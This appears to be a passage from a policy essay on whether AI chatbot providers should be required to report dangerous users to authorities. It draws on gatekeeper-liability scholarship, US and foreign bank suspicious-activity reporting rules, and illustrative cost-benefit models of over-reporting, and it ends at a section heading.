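| Tool A | 120 | 70 |
| Tool B | 110 | 60 |

An owner who ran the site alone would choose Tool A, which is also better for society. A hosting company on a fixed fee loses nothing when it removes a legal photograph, so it would choose Tool B.

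The interests of AI providers and their users diverge in the same way, and the problem is probably worse for reports than for bans. A provider that wrongly bans a subscriber loses the subscription, but a user who is wrongly reported in confidence may never find out and so may keep paying. Hamdani considered whether competition would restrain providers, since customers prefer companies that don't overreact, and thought it would in some markets but not in others. Customers of AI providers can't easily tell which companies overreact, because the published figures leave out referrals for threats.

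Hamdani suggested three solutions to the problem. Lawmakers could keep strict liability but reduce the penalties, which works only if the provider loses something each time it removes an item, as an auction site loses its commission. They could regulate the contract between provider and customer. Or the state could decide how much monitoring is enough, through a regulator or through courts applying a negligence standard, which asks whether the provider took reasonable care. A chatbot company that charges a flat monthly fee resembles the hosting company in the example, while one that bills business customers by usage is closer to the auction site.

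OpenAI's liability after the Tumbler Ridge shooting would have depended heavily on the rule. Under strict liability, it would have been liable for both of Van Rootselaar's accounts. Under an actual-knowledge rule, it would have been liable only for the account its staff had reviewed, because nobody there knew about the other until after the shooting. Under negligence, a court would ask whether a reasonable company's software would have caught a banned user coming back.

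A knowledge rule gives providers a reason not to look for wrongdoing, and strict liability can too. Kraakman (1998), in *Vicarious and Corporate Civil Liability*, explains that closer monitoring may uncover the evidence that makes a firm liable. He regards a negligence rule that penalises inadequate monitoring as the natural solution.

Liability also raises prices, and Hamdani (2003), in *Gatekeeper Liability*, warned that higher prices might drive away only law-abiding customers. Suppose a chatbot subscription rises from $20 to $30 a month to cover the provider's legal risk. A student who uses it for coursework may cancel, but a professional extortionist would hardly notice the increase. Hamdani added that liability pushes gatekeepers to monitor clients and stop some of them, so an assessment has to count both effects.

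Providers may turn people away as well as raise prices. In *Castaneda v. Olsher*, discussed on the law blog The Volokh Conspiracy, a tenant of a mobile home park was hurt in a gang shootout and sued the landlord for renting to gang members. The California Supreme Court refused to recognise a duty not to rent to gang members, partly because it expected landlords to protect themselves by turning away anyone who might be in a gang. A cautious AI provider might likewise turn away crime novelists, people who test computer security for a living, and people who tell a chatbot about violent thoughts because the thoughts frighten them.

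### Internet providers and their users' attacks

Lichtman and Posner (2004), in *Holding Internet Service Providers Accountable*, worried much less about overreaction. They wanted internet providers to bear some responsibility when customers spread viruses and other malicious code, but left open whether the standard should be strict liability or negligence. The people who write such code are hard to trace and usually can't pay for the damage. The provider controls the point at which the code enters the public network and can help identify its author.

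Lichtman and Posner thought Hamdani had misdescribed the problem, because sellers in any competitive market keep only part of the value that buyers get from a product. Internet access is different because each new subscriber also benefits friends, merchants and advertisers, who don't pay for the subscription. Restaurants also benefit their neighbours by drawing crowds, but nobody thinks this should exempt them from health inspections. If liability made access too expensive for some people, Lichtman and Posner would have the government subsidise it.

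That is a good reply to the worry about prices. It helps much less when a provider wrongly reports someone to the police, because a subsidy to subscribers doesn't make up for a mistaken raid on that person's flat.

Lichtman and Posner look for two features before they consider liability. One is control, meaning that the third party is well placed to detect or deter the bad act. The other is the activity level, which matters when a business unavoidably causes some harm. Making the business pay for that harm raises its prices and shrinks it to a size that reflects the harm. Delivery companies pay for their drivers' accidents partly for this reason. They don't pay when a driver starts a fight in a bar at the weekend, because the driver would probably have done that in any job.

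Hamdani disagrees on this point because he assumes that third-party liability is meant to prevent misconduct, not to shrink the third party's business. For AI, the answer may depend on the crime. Someone who wants to commit a school shooting could do it without a chatbot, so the shooting is more like the bar fight. If the French-speaking activist in Anthropic's September report could not have broken in anywhere without Claude, those break-ins look more like the delivery company's accidents.

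Lichtman and Posner treat control and activity level as only starting points for deciding liability. A telephone company could catch more crank callers by studying everybody's calling patterns, but they doubt that it should be liable for failing to, because doing so would reduce privacy and disrupt legitimate calls. AI providers differ from the telephone company in that their software already processes what users write, and many of them already scan it for danger. The objections about privacy and legitimate users still apply.

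They also want to leave room for victims to protect themselves. Drivers are liable for careless driving, but the law still expects pedestrians to look before they cross. Economists call whoever can prevent a harm at the lowest cost the "least-cost avoider", and *Mapping AI Policy* (2026), from the Institute for Law & AI, includes that principle among its considerations for AI regulation. In an invoice fraud, the least-cost avoider is often the target. The dental supplier could stop the fraud with one phone call if it knew it had a reason to call.

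### Large firms as public enforcers

Van Loo (2020), in *The New Gatekeepers*, describes how regulators in technology, banking, oil and pharmaceuticals have more recently required the largest companies to do some of the regulating themselves. These companies have to write contracts that let them inspect the businesses they deal with, and have to pressure or punish those that break the rules. Van Loo sees this as useful to agencies that are short of staff and money, but warns that bad design would create a large area of "unaccountable authority".

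AI providers already have much of that authority, because they set their own rules for bans and referrals. A reporting duty could reduce it by having a public body set the standard and decide what to do about the user, or increase it by requiring companies to report anyone who seemed dangerous and letting them decide what "dangerous" means.

*The Revival of Respondeat Superior and Evolution of Gatekeeper Liability* (2020) discusses the doctrine that makes employers liable for wrongs their employees commit at work, and treats a company's surveillance tools as strengthening the case for liability. By that reasoning, the more closely an AI provider watches its users, the more a court could expect from it. That may be fair, but it also penalises the companies that monitor users most closely.

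Little of this scholarship deals directly with companies that run AI models. Spier and Van Loo (2025) come close in *Foundations for Platform Liability*. They expect advances in AI to give bad actors unpredictable ways to turn platforms into weapons, and they want courts and lawmakers to use economic reasoning to decide who pays. The factors they consider include the platform's capacity to prevent harm and its incentives to protect bystanders, which roughly correspond to Kraakman's fourth and second conditions.

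*AI Gatekeepers* (Langenbucher, 2026) uses "gatekeepers" for a different group, the auditors, law firms and newer businesses that check whether a company's AI complies with regulation. According to Oxford Law Blogs (2026), the paper rejects strict liability for them and prefers rules on transparency and governance. The argument doesn't transfer directly, because a model provider has not vouched for its users. But Langenbucher's proposal for public disclosure of testing methods and standards could apply to the software that flags dangerous users, which outsiders know very little about.

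American policy has been moving away from provider liability. The framework that the White House published on 20 March 2026, which Tran (2026) examines in *Design Obligation or Third-Party Liability?*, recommends that states not hold developers liable for other people's unlawful use of their models. A reporting duty might be compatible with that recommendation because it would penalise a provider for failing to report and not for the user's crime, although a company fined after a shooting might see little difference.

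### AI providers against Kraakman's conditions

Direct punishment often fails against the users who worry people most. Van Rootselaar and the soldier in Las Vegas both killed themselves, and a prison sentence does not deter somebody who expects to die. Hackers abroad are mostly safe from arrest. Hu points out that prosecutors need other countries' cooperation and may have no extradition treaty. Punishment should work better against a stalker or fraudster who lives in the same country as the victim, if the police know who it is. A report makes punishment of those offenders more likely, but a report on a foreign state's hackers may do little more than help the authorities warn targets.

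It is harder to say whether providers have enough incentive to act without a law. The Mercatus Center, a research centre at George Mason University, noted that internet providers had systems to tell customers about infected computers, even though the systems raised costs and the providers were immune from liability. It argued that such informal enforcement probably works better than legal liability. AI companies also do a good deal voluntarily, including all the bans and referrals described above.

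But companies' voluntary efforts favor bans over disclosure. Closing an account takes little effort and protects the company's reputation. Telling outsiders takes staff time, may upset customers, and hands over a conversation in which the company's product may have helped the wrongdoer, while the benefit goes to strangers. Anthropic's known referrals, none of which protected an ordinary stranger, fit that pattern, though they are too few to settle it. This condition looks satisfied for disclosure and much less clearly for bans.

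The largest companies can afford detection, but small providers would find it harder. Detection is inaccurate for planned violence, even after human review, and much more accurate for computer break-ins at a named organisation. So the condition supports a duty to report computer intrusion more than a duty to report planned violence, although violence has driven the political debate.

Reliable prevention is the condition that AI providers fail most obviously, because a user can go somewhere else.

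### Displacement

Kraakman's gatekeepers usually control something the wrongdoer can't do without. Hu notes that wrongdoers get around them by finding suppliers who are less vigilant or easier to corrupt. Dangerous AI users don't need a corrupt supplier, because they can use open-weight models. As of late 2026, the best of these are only months behind the best closed models. Open-weight models could easily answer almost everything the dental supplier's enemy asked, and planning a shooting hardly requires an advanced model.

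For the hardest computer intrusions, a gap of some months still matters, because defenders can use the better models in the meantime to find and fix weaknesses in their systems. But the attackers with the most skill and money are also the most able to switch, as the Malian security authorities did when Anthropic banned the accounts behind their surveillance system.

Displacement weakens a ban after it is imposed, but it would weaken a reporting duty before any report is made. Once a provider has reported a user, the police have the information, so it matters little if the user moves to another model. But a statute is public, so people who plan carefully would learn that providers report users and would never mention their plans to a chatbot. Honest people with something private to discuss might leave too.

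A strong reply to this is that many offenders are careless or attached to one service. Van Rootselaar had a second account with the company that banned her. The Florida woman who threatened a sheriff's office said she used AI like a diary, and few people who use a service that way would leave it because of a new statute. The French-speaking activist used stolen keys to reach Claude when he could have downloaded a model for free. Police still catch criminals through their text messages and search histories, though people have had decades to learn that these can be used as evidence.

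One weakness of this reply is that nearly all the known cases come from providers' own records or from investigations that led back to a provider, so they include only people who kept using the service. Nobody knows how many left without being noticed. People who stay out of carelessness may also be less dangerous on average, though they can still carry out shootings, which don't take much technical skill.

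The largest open-weight models are also hard to run privately because they need much more computing power than a home computer has. Many people therefore use them through a hosting company, which can see requests as any other provider can. A law that covered hosting companies would narrow the gap but not close it, because smaller models run on ordinary computers and some hosts are in countries that would ignore the law.

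### An illustrative calculation

Suppose providers send 10,000 reports a year and 7 per cent are correct. All the figures here are invented for illustration. One in ten correct reports prevents $5 million of harm. Each report costs $2,000 to handle, and each person wrongly reported suffers $10,000 of harm in legal fees, lost work and distress.

The 700 correct reports prevent 70 harms, a benefit of $350 million. Handling all the reports costs $20 million and the 9,300 wrong ones do $93 million of damage, so the total cost is $113 million and the duty is well worth having. If only 1 per cent of the reports are correct, they prevent ten harms, a benefit of $50 million, and the total cost rises to $119 million, so the duty does more harm than good.

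In both cases the people wrongly reported suffer most of the harm, and neither the provider nor the police bear any of it. This is another example of Hamdani's divergence of interests. A provider that faced a penalty for every missed attacker would have no financial reason to stop at 7 per cent, or at 1 per cent.

With these figures, the benefits equal the costs when about 2.4 per cent of reports are right, or roughly one in 42. In the 7 per cent case, the benefits would therefore exceed the costs until the law had driven away about two-thirds of the dangerous users, assuming the 9,300 innocent people stayed and were still wrongly reported.

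Lawmakers should loosen the trigger for reporting only while the extra reports are worth sending, which is a stricter test than whether reports are worthwhile on average. In the earlier invented example of a billion users, almost 3 per cent of reports were right after looser human review, so the duty passes the average test. But the looser standard added about 20,000 wrong reports along with 135 right ones. At the dollar values used here, those extra reports would prevent about $68 million of harm and cost about $240 million, so lawmakers should prefer the stricter standard even though the looser one does some good overall.

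The result depends heavily on how much a wrong report harms someone and how much harm a correct one prevents. The table uses the same $2,000 handling cost and one-in-ten success rate.

| Harm prevented by a successful report | Harm to each person wrongly reported | Share of reports that must be right to break even |
|---|---|---|
| $5 million | $500, for a quiet check of police records | 0.5% |
| $5 million | $10,000 | 2.4% |
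| $5 million | $100,000, for an armed raid | 17% |
| $50,000, for a fraud on a small firm | $10,000 | 80% |

A low threshold for reporting threats to life can therefore make sense if the police begin with discreet checks, but it is hard to defend if they begin with an armed raid. How often the police prevent a harm after a correct report matters as much. If they did so one time in fifty instead of one in ten, a duty under which 7 per cent of reports were correct would cost more than it saved.

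For the dental supplier, at least four in five reports would have to be right for a duty to call the police to do more good than harm. Lawmakers could limit police reports about small frauds to cases where the evidence is nearly conclusive. They could also have the provider send the firm an anonymous warning, which would harm an innocent user much less and so could be required on weaker evidence.

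## How suspicious activity reporting works in banks

US banks have had to report suspicious customers for decades under the Bank Secrecy Act, a set of laws that Congress began passing in 1970. Proposals like Marple's would place a similar requirement on AI providers.

Suppose the user who was researching the dental supplier goes through with the fraud. On a Tuesday, the firm's accounts clerk believes that a supplier has changed banks and sends $48,000 to a new account. The account is at another American bank and belongs to a man who opened it three weeks earlier as a self-employed decorator. On Wednesday he sends $46,000 abroad. He may be the fraudster or a money mule, someone who passes on stolen money for a fraudster, sometimes unknowingly.

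### From the account to the investigator

Before opening the account, the bank had to take the man's name, date of birth, address and taxpayer number, and verify his identity. It also asked what he wanted the account for, so that it would know what activity to expect. For a decorator, that would be modest payments from householders and some spending on paint.

The bank's software compares each customer's payments with the payments the bank expects and with known signs of fraud. In June 2026 the U.S. Treasury Department gave examples of those signs, including a large transfer to a newly added payee, several accounts with similar identifying details, and logins from places far apart. Wednesday's transfer went to a new payee, so the software raises an alert.

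An analyst opens the alert the following Monday and sees a nearly empty account, one large payment from a dental supplier, and a transfer abroad the next day. The analyst may ask the customer where the money came from. If the explanation is good, the bank closes the alert. FinCEN (2025) told banks that they don't have to record why they decided against filing a report, and that a short note is usually enough if they choose to write one.

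If there is no good explanation, the analyst applies a legal test. According to eCFR's *Reports by banks of suspicious transactions*, the online text of the federal rule, a bank must file a SAR when a transaction involves at least $5,000 and the bank "knows, suspects, or has reason to suspect" any of the following:

- The money comes from crime, or the customer is trying to hide that it does.
- The customer designed the transaction to evade the Bank Secrecy Act's requirements, for example by splitting up a cash deposit to stay under the $10,000 level above which banks report cash automatically.
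- The transaction has no apparent lawful purpose or is out of character for the customer, and the bank has looked into it and knows of no reasonable explanation.

"Has reason to suspect" is much broader than actual knowledge, because a bank can't excuse missing obvious signs by saying that nobody there noticed them. The out-of-character test is broader still, because the analyst doesn't have to say which crime the decorator committed, only that the payments make no sense for a decorator.

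The bank's job is easier than an AI provider's in one respect. The rule applies to transactions a customer has made or attempted, so the analyst judges something that has already happened. An employee reading the dental conversations on Friday would have to predict what the user would do.

The bank has 30 calendar days to file after it first detects facts that may justify a report. If it has no suspect, it can take another 30 days to find one, up to a maximum of 60 in total. Under the guidance that bank examiners use, the period starts when a review gives the bank reason to suspect something, which is usually later than the software's alert. If the analyst reaches that point on Monday, the report is due about five weeks after the dental firm paid. In urgent cases, such as ongoing money laundering, the bank must also phone the police immediately.

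A 30-day reporting deadline would have been quick enough for Tumbler Ridge, where the shooting happened more than seven months after OpenAI's review. It would be too slow for the intruders in Anthropic's September report, some of whom stole data within hours of getting in.

The bank sends the SAR to FinCEN, the Financial Crimes Enforcement Network, which is part of the Treasury. The bank keeps its supporting documents for five years and must hand them to investigators who ask. The U.S. Code requires FinCEN to pass the reports to the appropriate investigators, but investigators also search its database themselves. In the 2025 fiscal year, FinCEN counted 464 agencies with access to its search tool and almost 64 million searches, most of them through systems that some federal agencies have connected to the data.

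If the dental firm complains to the FBI, an agent who searches for the decorator's name will find the SAR, along with any that other banks have filed on him, and can then ask his bank for the records behind it. An agent who doesn't know where a suspect banks can ask FinCEN to send the name to thousands of financial institutions at once, if there is credible evidence of terrorism or money laundering. Investigators made 1,065 of these requests in the 2025 fiscal year, covering 6,883 subjects, and got 64,259 positive replies.

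### Secrecy, immunity and penalties

A bank that files a suspicious activity report (SAR) is not allowed to tell anyone involved in the transaction about it, including whoever sent the money. If somebody demands the report in a lawsuit, the bank must refuse and tell FinCEN, the US Treasury bureau that collects SARs, about the demand. Disclosure could alert a suspect, put the bank's staff in danger or make banks less willing to report.

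But the law keeps only the report secret, and banks may still discuss the facts behind it. FinCEN's *Joint Statement on Suspicious Activity Report Confidentiality Considerations Regarding Communications with Customers* (2026), issued with four banking regulators, confirms that a bank may discuss the dates, amounts and parties of a suspicious transaction with the customer or third parties. The bank may even tell the customer that it is closing the account because of suspected fraud, as long as it doesn't reveal that a SAR exists. So the decorator's bank could lawfully call the dental firm's bank on Monday and explain why the payment looks wrong. A law for AI providers could likewise keep the report secret and still let the provider give the target the facts.

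Under a very broad safe harbour, a bank that reports a possible crime to the government is immune from private lawsuits over the report, even if no rule required it and even if the bank's contract with the customer promised confidentiality. It is also immune for not telling the customer, or anyone else the report identifies, about the report. The immunity does not cover legal action by the government.

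Federal appeals courts disagree about whether a bank must act in good faith to be immune from lawsuits over its reports. In *Lopez v. First Union* (1997), the Eleventh Circuit required a good-faith suspicion that somebody had broken the law. In *Lee v. Bankers Trust* (1999), the Second Circuit found no such condition in the statute. Under that reading, a person whom a bank reports out of spite may have no claim against it. Lawmakers who copied this immunity for AI providers would have to choose between the two readings, and the choice would matter a lot to users reported to the police over jokes or novels.

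Failing to file can lead to civil and criminal penalties. eCFR's *Penalty adjustment and table* sets the maximum civil penalty for a wilful violation at $71,545 to $286,184, depending on the sum involved. The maximum is $1,430 for a negligent violation and $111,308 for a pattern of negligence. Under the U.S. Code, a wilful violation can also be a crime, punishable by a fine of up to $250,000, up to five years in prison, or both.

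Those amounts look small for a large bank, but they add up across violations, and the government can penalize some violations for each day they continue. FinCEN imposed more than $1.3 billion in civil penalties in the 2025 fiscal year, nearly all of it on TD Bank. That case concerned years of weak monitoring across the bank rather than a few missed reports.

In April 2026 FinCEN proposed to focus more explicitly on failures of that kind. A bank that had set up a proper programme would generally face major enforcement only for "significant or systemic failures", according to JD Supra's *FinCEN’s Proposed AML Regime Changes Focus on Results Not Paper*. FinCEN also accepts in the proposal that no bank can catch every illicit transaction. A similar rule would suit AI providers, since even good reviewers miss some people who are planning violence.

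### Britain and Canada

In the UK, a bank sends its SARs to the National Crime Agency and may need the agency's consent before making a payment. Under the Proceeds of Crime Act 2002, a bank can commit a money-laundering offence by moving money it suspects is criminal. It has a defence if it reports its suspicion first and waits for the agency's answer. If the agency doesn't refuse within seven working days, the bank can go ahead. A refusal stops the payment for another 31 days, which a court can extend. If the decorator's account had been in London and his bank had become suspicious in time, it might have held the $46,000 while it waited.

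Waiting for consent can hurt innocent customers. Jayesh Shah and his wife sued HSBC for more than $300 million, which they said they had lost because the bank delayed their payments while it sought consent. The High Court ruled against them in 2012. For an AI provider, a consent rule would mean suspending an account until an authority replied. A business that depends on the model could hardly operate during a week's suspension, and a dangerous user would know at once that something was wrong.

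Canadian banks report to FINTRAC, a financial intelligence unit, as soon as practicable once they have reasonable grounds to suspect money laundering or terrorist financing, whatever the sum. American investigators can search their country's database of bank reports, but Canadian police can't search FINTRAC's. Instead, FINTRAC analyses the reports and must pass information to the police when it reasonably suspects this would help a money-laundering or terrorism investigation. Its analysts therefore screen the banks' suspicions before the police see them, much as Van Dort's tipline would screen reports about chatbot users, but useful reports may not reach the police if the analysts miss them.

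### What the dental firm gets

The American rule requires the decorator's bank to file a SAR, but not to warn the dental firm, stop the transfer or return the money. The firm will probably discover the fraud when its real supplier asks about the unpaid invoice.

The firm also can't easily sue over a missing report. Courts, including the Sixth Circuit in *AmSouth Bank v. Dale* (2004), have generally held that the Bank Secrecy Act gives victims no right to sue because it leaves enforcement to the government. The firm can't find out whether the bank filed, since the secrecy rule keeps SARs out of private lawsuits, but it can still ask for the underlying transaction records.

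Ordinary negligence law is not much help either, because the firm is not a customer of the decorator's bank. In *Eisenberg v. Wachovia Bank* (2002), the Fourth Circuit held that Wachovia owed no duty of care to a man who had wired money to a fraudster's account there, because he was not its customer. The court feared that any other rule would expose banks to almost unlimited claims.

People harmed by a bank's customer can sometimes sue the bank. In *Lerner v. Fleet Bank* (2006), a lawyer had stolen money he was holding for investors, and the Second Circuit let the investors' negligence claims go ahead because the bank had seen clear signs that he was misusing accounts he held for others. Victims can also sue a bank for helping a fraud, but most states require proof that the bank actually knew what its customer was doing.

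Lawmakers who copied the bank model for AI would therefore adopt a system that mainly serves investigators. Even if a provider had identified a target and reported the user, the target would have no right to a warning and probably no legal claim against the provider for failing to give one.

### The parts that reach victims

Some victims do get help, usually after they report the crime themselves. FinCEN's Rapid Response Program tries to recover money that fraudsters have sent abroad. The victim or the victim's bank complains to law enforcement, which refers the case to FinCEN, and FinCEN asks its counterpart in the receiving country to stop the money and send it back. According to FinCEN (2026), the programme has helped stop $1.8 billion and recover more than $1 billion for 5,790 victims since 2015.

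Speed is critical because FinCEN is most likely to recover a transfer when the victim reports it within 72 hours. The dental firm paid on Tuesday, so that period ended on Friday, before the analyst had opened the alert. A call from the AI provider on the Friday before the payment, when it read the conversations, would have come before the firm lost any money. A call on the day of the payment would still have left time to try to recover it.

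The programme is also fairly small. Law enforcement made 392 referrals in the 2025 fiscal year, involving about $363 million, or an average of roughly $925,000 each. Foreign authorities froze half of that money, and victims got back about a quarter of it. The dental firm's $48,000 would be a small case. Because the first transfer stayed inside the United States, the case would probably go first to the FBI's Recovery Asset Team, which asks American banks to freeze stolen money.

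Banks can also warn one another. Section 314(b) of the USA PATRIOT Act, a 2001 law, protects registered financial institutions from liability when they share information about suspected money laundering or terrorism. In June 2026 FinCEN confirmed that this includes suspected fraud, even if the bank has not traced any laundered money. The decorator's bank could give another bank the device numbers and internet addresses linked to his account, which might reveal other accounts the same person controls.

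Daniel Stipano, a former senior official at a US banking regulator, told American Banker that no court has tested whether the protection covers fraud (*Banks can share fraud data in real time, Fincen says*, 2026). The industry wants Congress to settle the question. Sharing is voluntary, and only about 65,000 of the 4.8 million SARs in the 2025 fiscal year mentioned it. AI providers and victims can't join, so a provider that knew about the false invoice could not use this channel to tell the firm's bank.

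Australia has gone furthest in involving other industries. Its parliament passed the Scams Prevention Framework in February 2025, which is meant to cover banks, telecoms companies and digital platforms such as social media and messaging services. The duties take effect as the government designates each industry. Designated companies must take reasonable steps to prevent, detect and disrupt scams, and must pass intelligence about them to the regulator. They must also give customers a way to complain and seek compensation. The largest penalties exceed A$50 million. A company that blocks suspicious activity while it investigates has legal protection for up to 28 days if it acts in good faith and proportionately.

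The Australian law is in some ways a closer model for AI than the Bank Secrecy Act, because it covers companies that carry a fraudster's messages as well as those that carry the money. It requires a platform to act on the scam, whereas an American bank can meet its SAR duty by filing a form. But the first industries the government named do not include chatbot companies, and the law applies to scams that deceive consumers, including small businesses. It could cover the false invoice, but not a plan to shoot someone or a break-in that involves no deception.

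### What would carry over to an AI provider

| Feature of bank reporting | Would it carry over? |
|---|---|
| Verified identity | Mostly not. Many users give only an email address, a phone number or a payment card, and a stolen key points to the wrong person |
| Structured data | Only in part. Payments have amounts, dates and payees, while conversations have to be interpreted |
| An expert recipient | Not yet. No US agency has FinCEN's role for threats found in chatbot conversations |
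| Decades of guidance | No. Providers have their own criteria and a few public cases |
| Immunity for reporting | Yes, if lawmakers grant it |
| Secrecy for the report but not the facts | Yes, and it would leave room for warnings |
| Keeping the evidence for investigators | Yes, at a cost to privacy |
| Penalties aimed at systemic failures | Yes, if a regulator can inspect providers' systems |

Lawmakers could write the last four into a statute fairly quickly. The others would take longer, and some may never fit. Checking every user's identity would also put off people with innocent reasons for privacy, and it would not necessarily reveal the culprit. The decorator may be only the mule, even though his bank verified his identity.

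The lack of structured data is less of an obstacle for reporting computer intrusion than for reporting violence. A provider that catches somebody attacking a company can often report internet addresses, stolen files and the name of the target, which investigators could search for much as they search for account numbers. A threat in a conversation has no equivalent of the banks' $5,000 minimum, so the provider must decide how serious it is.

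Guidance takes a long time to build up. US banks have used a single reporting form since 1996, yet FinCEN was still explaining in 2025 that they don't have to document a decision not to file, and in 2026 that they may talk to customers about suspected fraud. A law for AI providers would start with more basic questions unanswered, such as whether it is suspicious for a user to ask who runs a firm's accounts department.

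## Over-reporting: why banks file too much, and what the reports achieve

A bank's analyst should file a SAR when a payment looks suspicious, but the bank also considers its costs. Filing takes staff time, while not filing costs nothing unless the authorities later discover a crime and fine the bank for missing it. So filing is cheaper whenever the fine, multiplied by the chance of being fined, exceeds the cost of the report.

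### Cost divided by fine

A bank minimizes its expected costs by filing a report whenever the chance of being fined for not filing exceeds the report's cost divided by the fine. If a report costs $500 and the fine is $5 million, the bank should file whenever that chance is above 1 in 10,000. If the fine is $50 million, the threshold falls to 1 in 100,000.

Those are the odds that the bank will be punished, and the authorities never discover many of the crimes that banks miss. If they discover one in ten, a bank facing the $5 million fine should report any customer who has more than a 1 in 1,000 chance of being a criminal.

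Bankers call this defensive filing. William Fox, then FinCEN's director, defined it as reporting something that "really is not suspicious" and said everybody knew it was happening, according to the compliance website BankersOnline.

The $5 million figure is invented, and it is well above the legal maximum of $286,184 for one wilful violation. At that maximum the threshold would be about 1 in 570. But a bank has reason to fear that an examiner who finds one missed report will look for others and end up with a much larger case. *Anti-Money Laundering* (2020), a review by the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, found that examiners cited about 23 per cent of the banks they supervised each year for breaking Bank Secrecy Act rules. Only a small share of those violations involved the kind of weakness that can oblige a regulator to take formal action.

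Nothing discourages banks from filing too many reports. Jim Richards, who used to run Wells Fargo's anti-money-laundering work, told Butler in *More SARs, not better ones* that nobody has ever got into trouble for filing too much and probably nobody ever will. In *Testimony of Greg Baer*, Baer, speaking for large banks, complained to a Senate committee in 2018 that examiners grade banks' reporting without knowing about or considering the cases it helps to solve.

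According to Banking Exchange's *FinCEN Underestimates Time Required to File Suspicious Activity Report*, FinCEN estimates that a SAR takes 1.98 hours, while a survey by the Bank Policy Institute, which represents large banks, put it at 21.41. The institute (2024) divided all the hours of the staff who work on SARs by the number of SARs filed. Its figure is a fair measure of the labor the whole system requires, since it includes the alerts that came to nothing, but it is too high for the decision whether to file, because by then the analyst has already done most of the work. If we assume, for illustration, a wage of $60 an hour, FinCEN's estimate makes a report cost about $120, and the threshold at a $5 million fine is then about 1 in 42,000.

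Not filing can also cost money, because a bank that expects an examiner to question its decision may write a memo explaining it. If the memo costs $400 and the report $500, filing costs only $100 more than not filing, and the threshold for filing falls from 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 50,000.

An AI provider would have more to fear from failing to report than a bank does. The authorities may never find a launderer whom a bank missed, but after a shooting the police usually search the killer's devices, and reporters ask which chatbots the killer used. If a report cost $500 and the fine for missing an attacker were $5 million, the provider would want to report anybody with more than a 0.01 per cent chance of carrying out an attack. In the earlier invented calculation, at least 2.4 per cent of reports of threats to life had to be right for them to do more good than harm, so the provider's threshold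 would be 240 times too low.

### Crying wolf

Előd Takáts, an economist then at Princeton, built the first formal model of this problem in *A Theory of "Crying Wolf"* (2006). The model has one bank and one government. The bank can pay to look into a transaction, which gives it a signal that is usually right, and then it either files a report or stays silent. The government sees only whether the bank filed a report, and uses that to decide how hard to investigate. The government fines the bank if it proves money laundering that the bank didn't report, but never fines it for reporting an honest customer.

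In an invented example of the model, 100 of 10,000 transactions are money laundering, and the bank's signal is right 90% of the time. The signal correctly flags 90 laundering transactions and wrongly flags 990 honest ones. It leaves 10 laundering transactions unflagged, along with 8,910 honest ones. Checking a transaction costs $100, a report costs $500, and the government uncovers a tenth of the laundering that the bank doesn't report.

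| Fine for a missed report | What the bank does | Reports | Share of reports that are right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Below about $171,000 | Doesn't bother to check | None | |
| About $171,000 to $4.46 million | Checks, and reports the customers who look suspicious | 1,080 | 8.3% |
| Above $4.46 million | Checks, and reports everybody | 10,000 | 1% |

The upper limit on the fine is $4.46 million, because above that the bank reports even customers it has checked and found unremarkable. One in 892 of these customers is a launderer, and the government catches a tenth of those, so the bank's chance of being fined for not reporting an unremarkable customer is 1 in 8,920. Above the limit, the expected fine is more than the $500 a report costs.

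At that point the reports give investigators no information, because every customer has been reported. In Takáts's model, the government prosecutes the same amount of laundering as it would with no reports, but society is worse off than with no fines because it has paid for 10,000 checks and 10,000 reports. As fines rise, prosecutions first go up and then fall back to where they started. Takáts calls this an "Information Laffer curve", after the idea that tax revenue eventually falls as tax rates rise.

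Takáts draws two remedies from the same calculation. The government can lower the fine, and it can charge banks a fee for each report so that reporting an unremarkable customer is no longer worthwhile. With the $5 million fine and the numbers above, failing to report such a customer costs the bank $560.54 on average, so a fee of $61 on top of the $500 cost of filing would be enough to stop those reports. Takáts argues for the fee because every report makes all the others slightly less useful, and the bank that files it doesn't bear that loss. The government could return the money to the banks as a group without weakening the incentive.

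Takáts finds that fines for failing to report should fall as the crime becomes more harmful, because the government will investigate a more harmful crime harder, which already makes it riskier for a bank not to report. If the government in the example uncovered a fifth of unreported laundering instead of a tenth, the fine above which the bank reports everybody would halve to $2.23 million. After an attack, lawmakers usually want both more investigation and bigger fines. Takáts thought the Patriot Act, which Congress passed after the attacks of 11 September 2001, was an understandable mistake of this kind.

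The extreme result depends on the government seeing nothing except whether a report exists. Real SARs have names, amounts and a written account of what happened, so an investigator can sort strong ones from weak ones. Takáts correctly answers that a short form can't convey everything the bank knows, but it still conveys some of it. A report from an AI provider could include the conversation itself, so it would probably leave out less of what the provider knows than a bank's report does. Weak reports would then waste the time of the people who sort them without making the strong ones worthless.

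### Testing the model

Takáts checked his predictions against American figures from 1996 to 2004. FinCEN's fines for failing to file rose from $0.1 million in 2002 to $35 million in 2004. Filings by banks and similar institutions grew by about 20,000 a year before 2001 and by about 45,000 a year afterwards. Prosecutions in which money laundering was the most serious charge peaked in 1999 and then declined.

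That fits the model, but the evidence covers only one country over a few years, and prosecutors may have had other reasons to bring fewer laundering cases after 2001. The count also leaves out any case where a SAR helped convict someone of a more serious crime.

A better test comes from Italy. In *The impact of anti-money laundering oversight on banks' suspicious transaction reporting*, Gara, Manaresi and colleagues (2019) used records on 736 banks in 2012 and 2013, 325 of which the authorities inspected. They matched inspected banks with similar uninspected ones and compared how each group's reporting changed. Inspections raised the number of reports by about 18 per cent, and nearly all of the effect came from inspections that ended in a reprimand or penalty.

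After an inspection, banks filed about as many extra low-risk reports as high-risk ones, according to the risk scores that Italy's financial intelligence unit gives every report. The increases were 1.6 and 1.7 reports per bank each quarter. If the banks had been crying wolf, the extra reports would have been mostly poor ones. The banks also scored their own reports, and the number they labelled high-risk rose by 17 per cent, while the number they labelled low-risk rose by only 7 per cent. Gara and colleagues suggest that the banks had either become better at spotting risk or wanted to look as if they had. The intelligence unit's scores fit the second explanation better.

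This is good evidence that moderate pressure doesn't ruin the reports, but weaker evidence about heavy pressure. The typical bank in the sample filed two reports a quarter, while some banks file hundreds a day, and a reprimand letter is much milder than a billion-dollar penalty. All four researchers worked for the Bank of Italy, which carries out many of the inspections. They mention an earlier comparison by Unger and van Waarden, who found that more flexible rules made reports more informative in the Netherlands, where supervisors relied on education, but only more numerous in the United States, where supervisors relied on harsh sanctions.

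Some banks report too little. In *Dirty Money*, Gao, Pacelli and colleagues (2022) found that American banks under more pressure to make profits report less strictly and attract criminal customers as a result. Areas where banks compete harder and earn less have more SARs, apparently because they have more suspicious activity to report. So a rising number of SARs can mean that banks are over-cautious, or that some of them have been too lax. An AI provider known to be lax about dangerous users might attract them in the same way.

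### The number of reports

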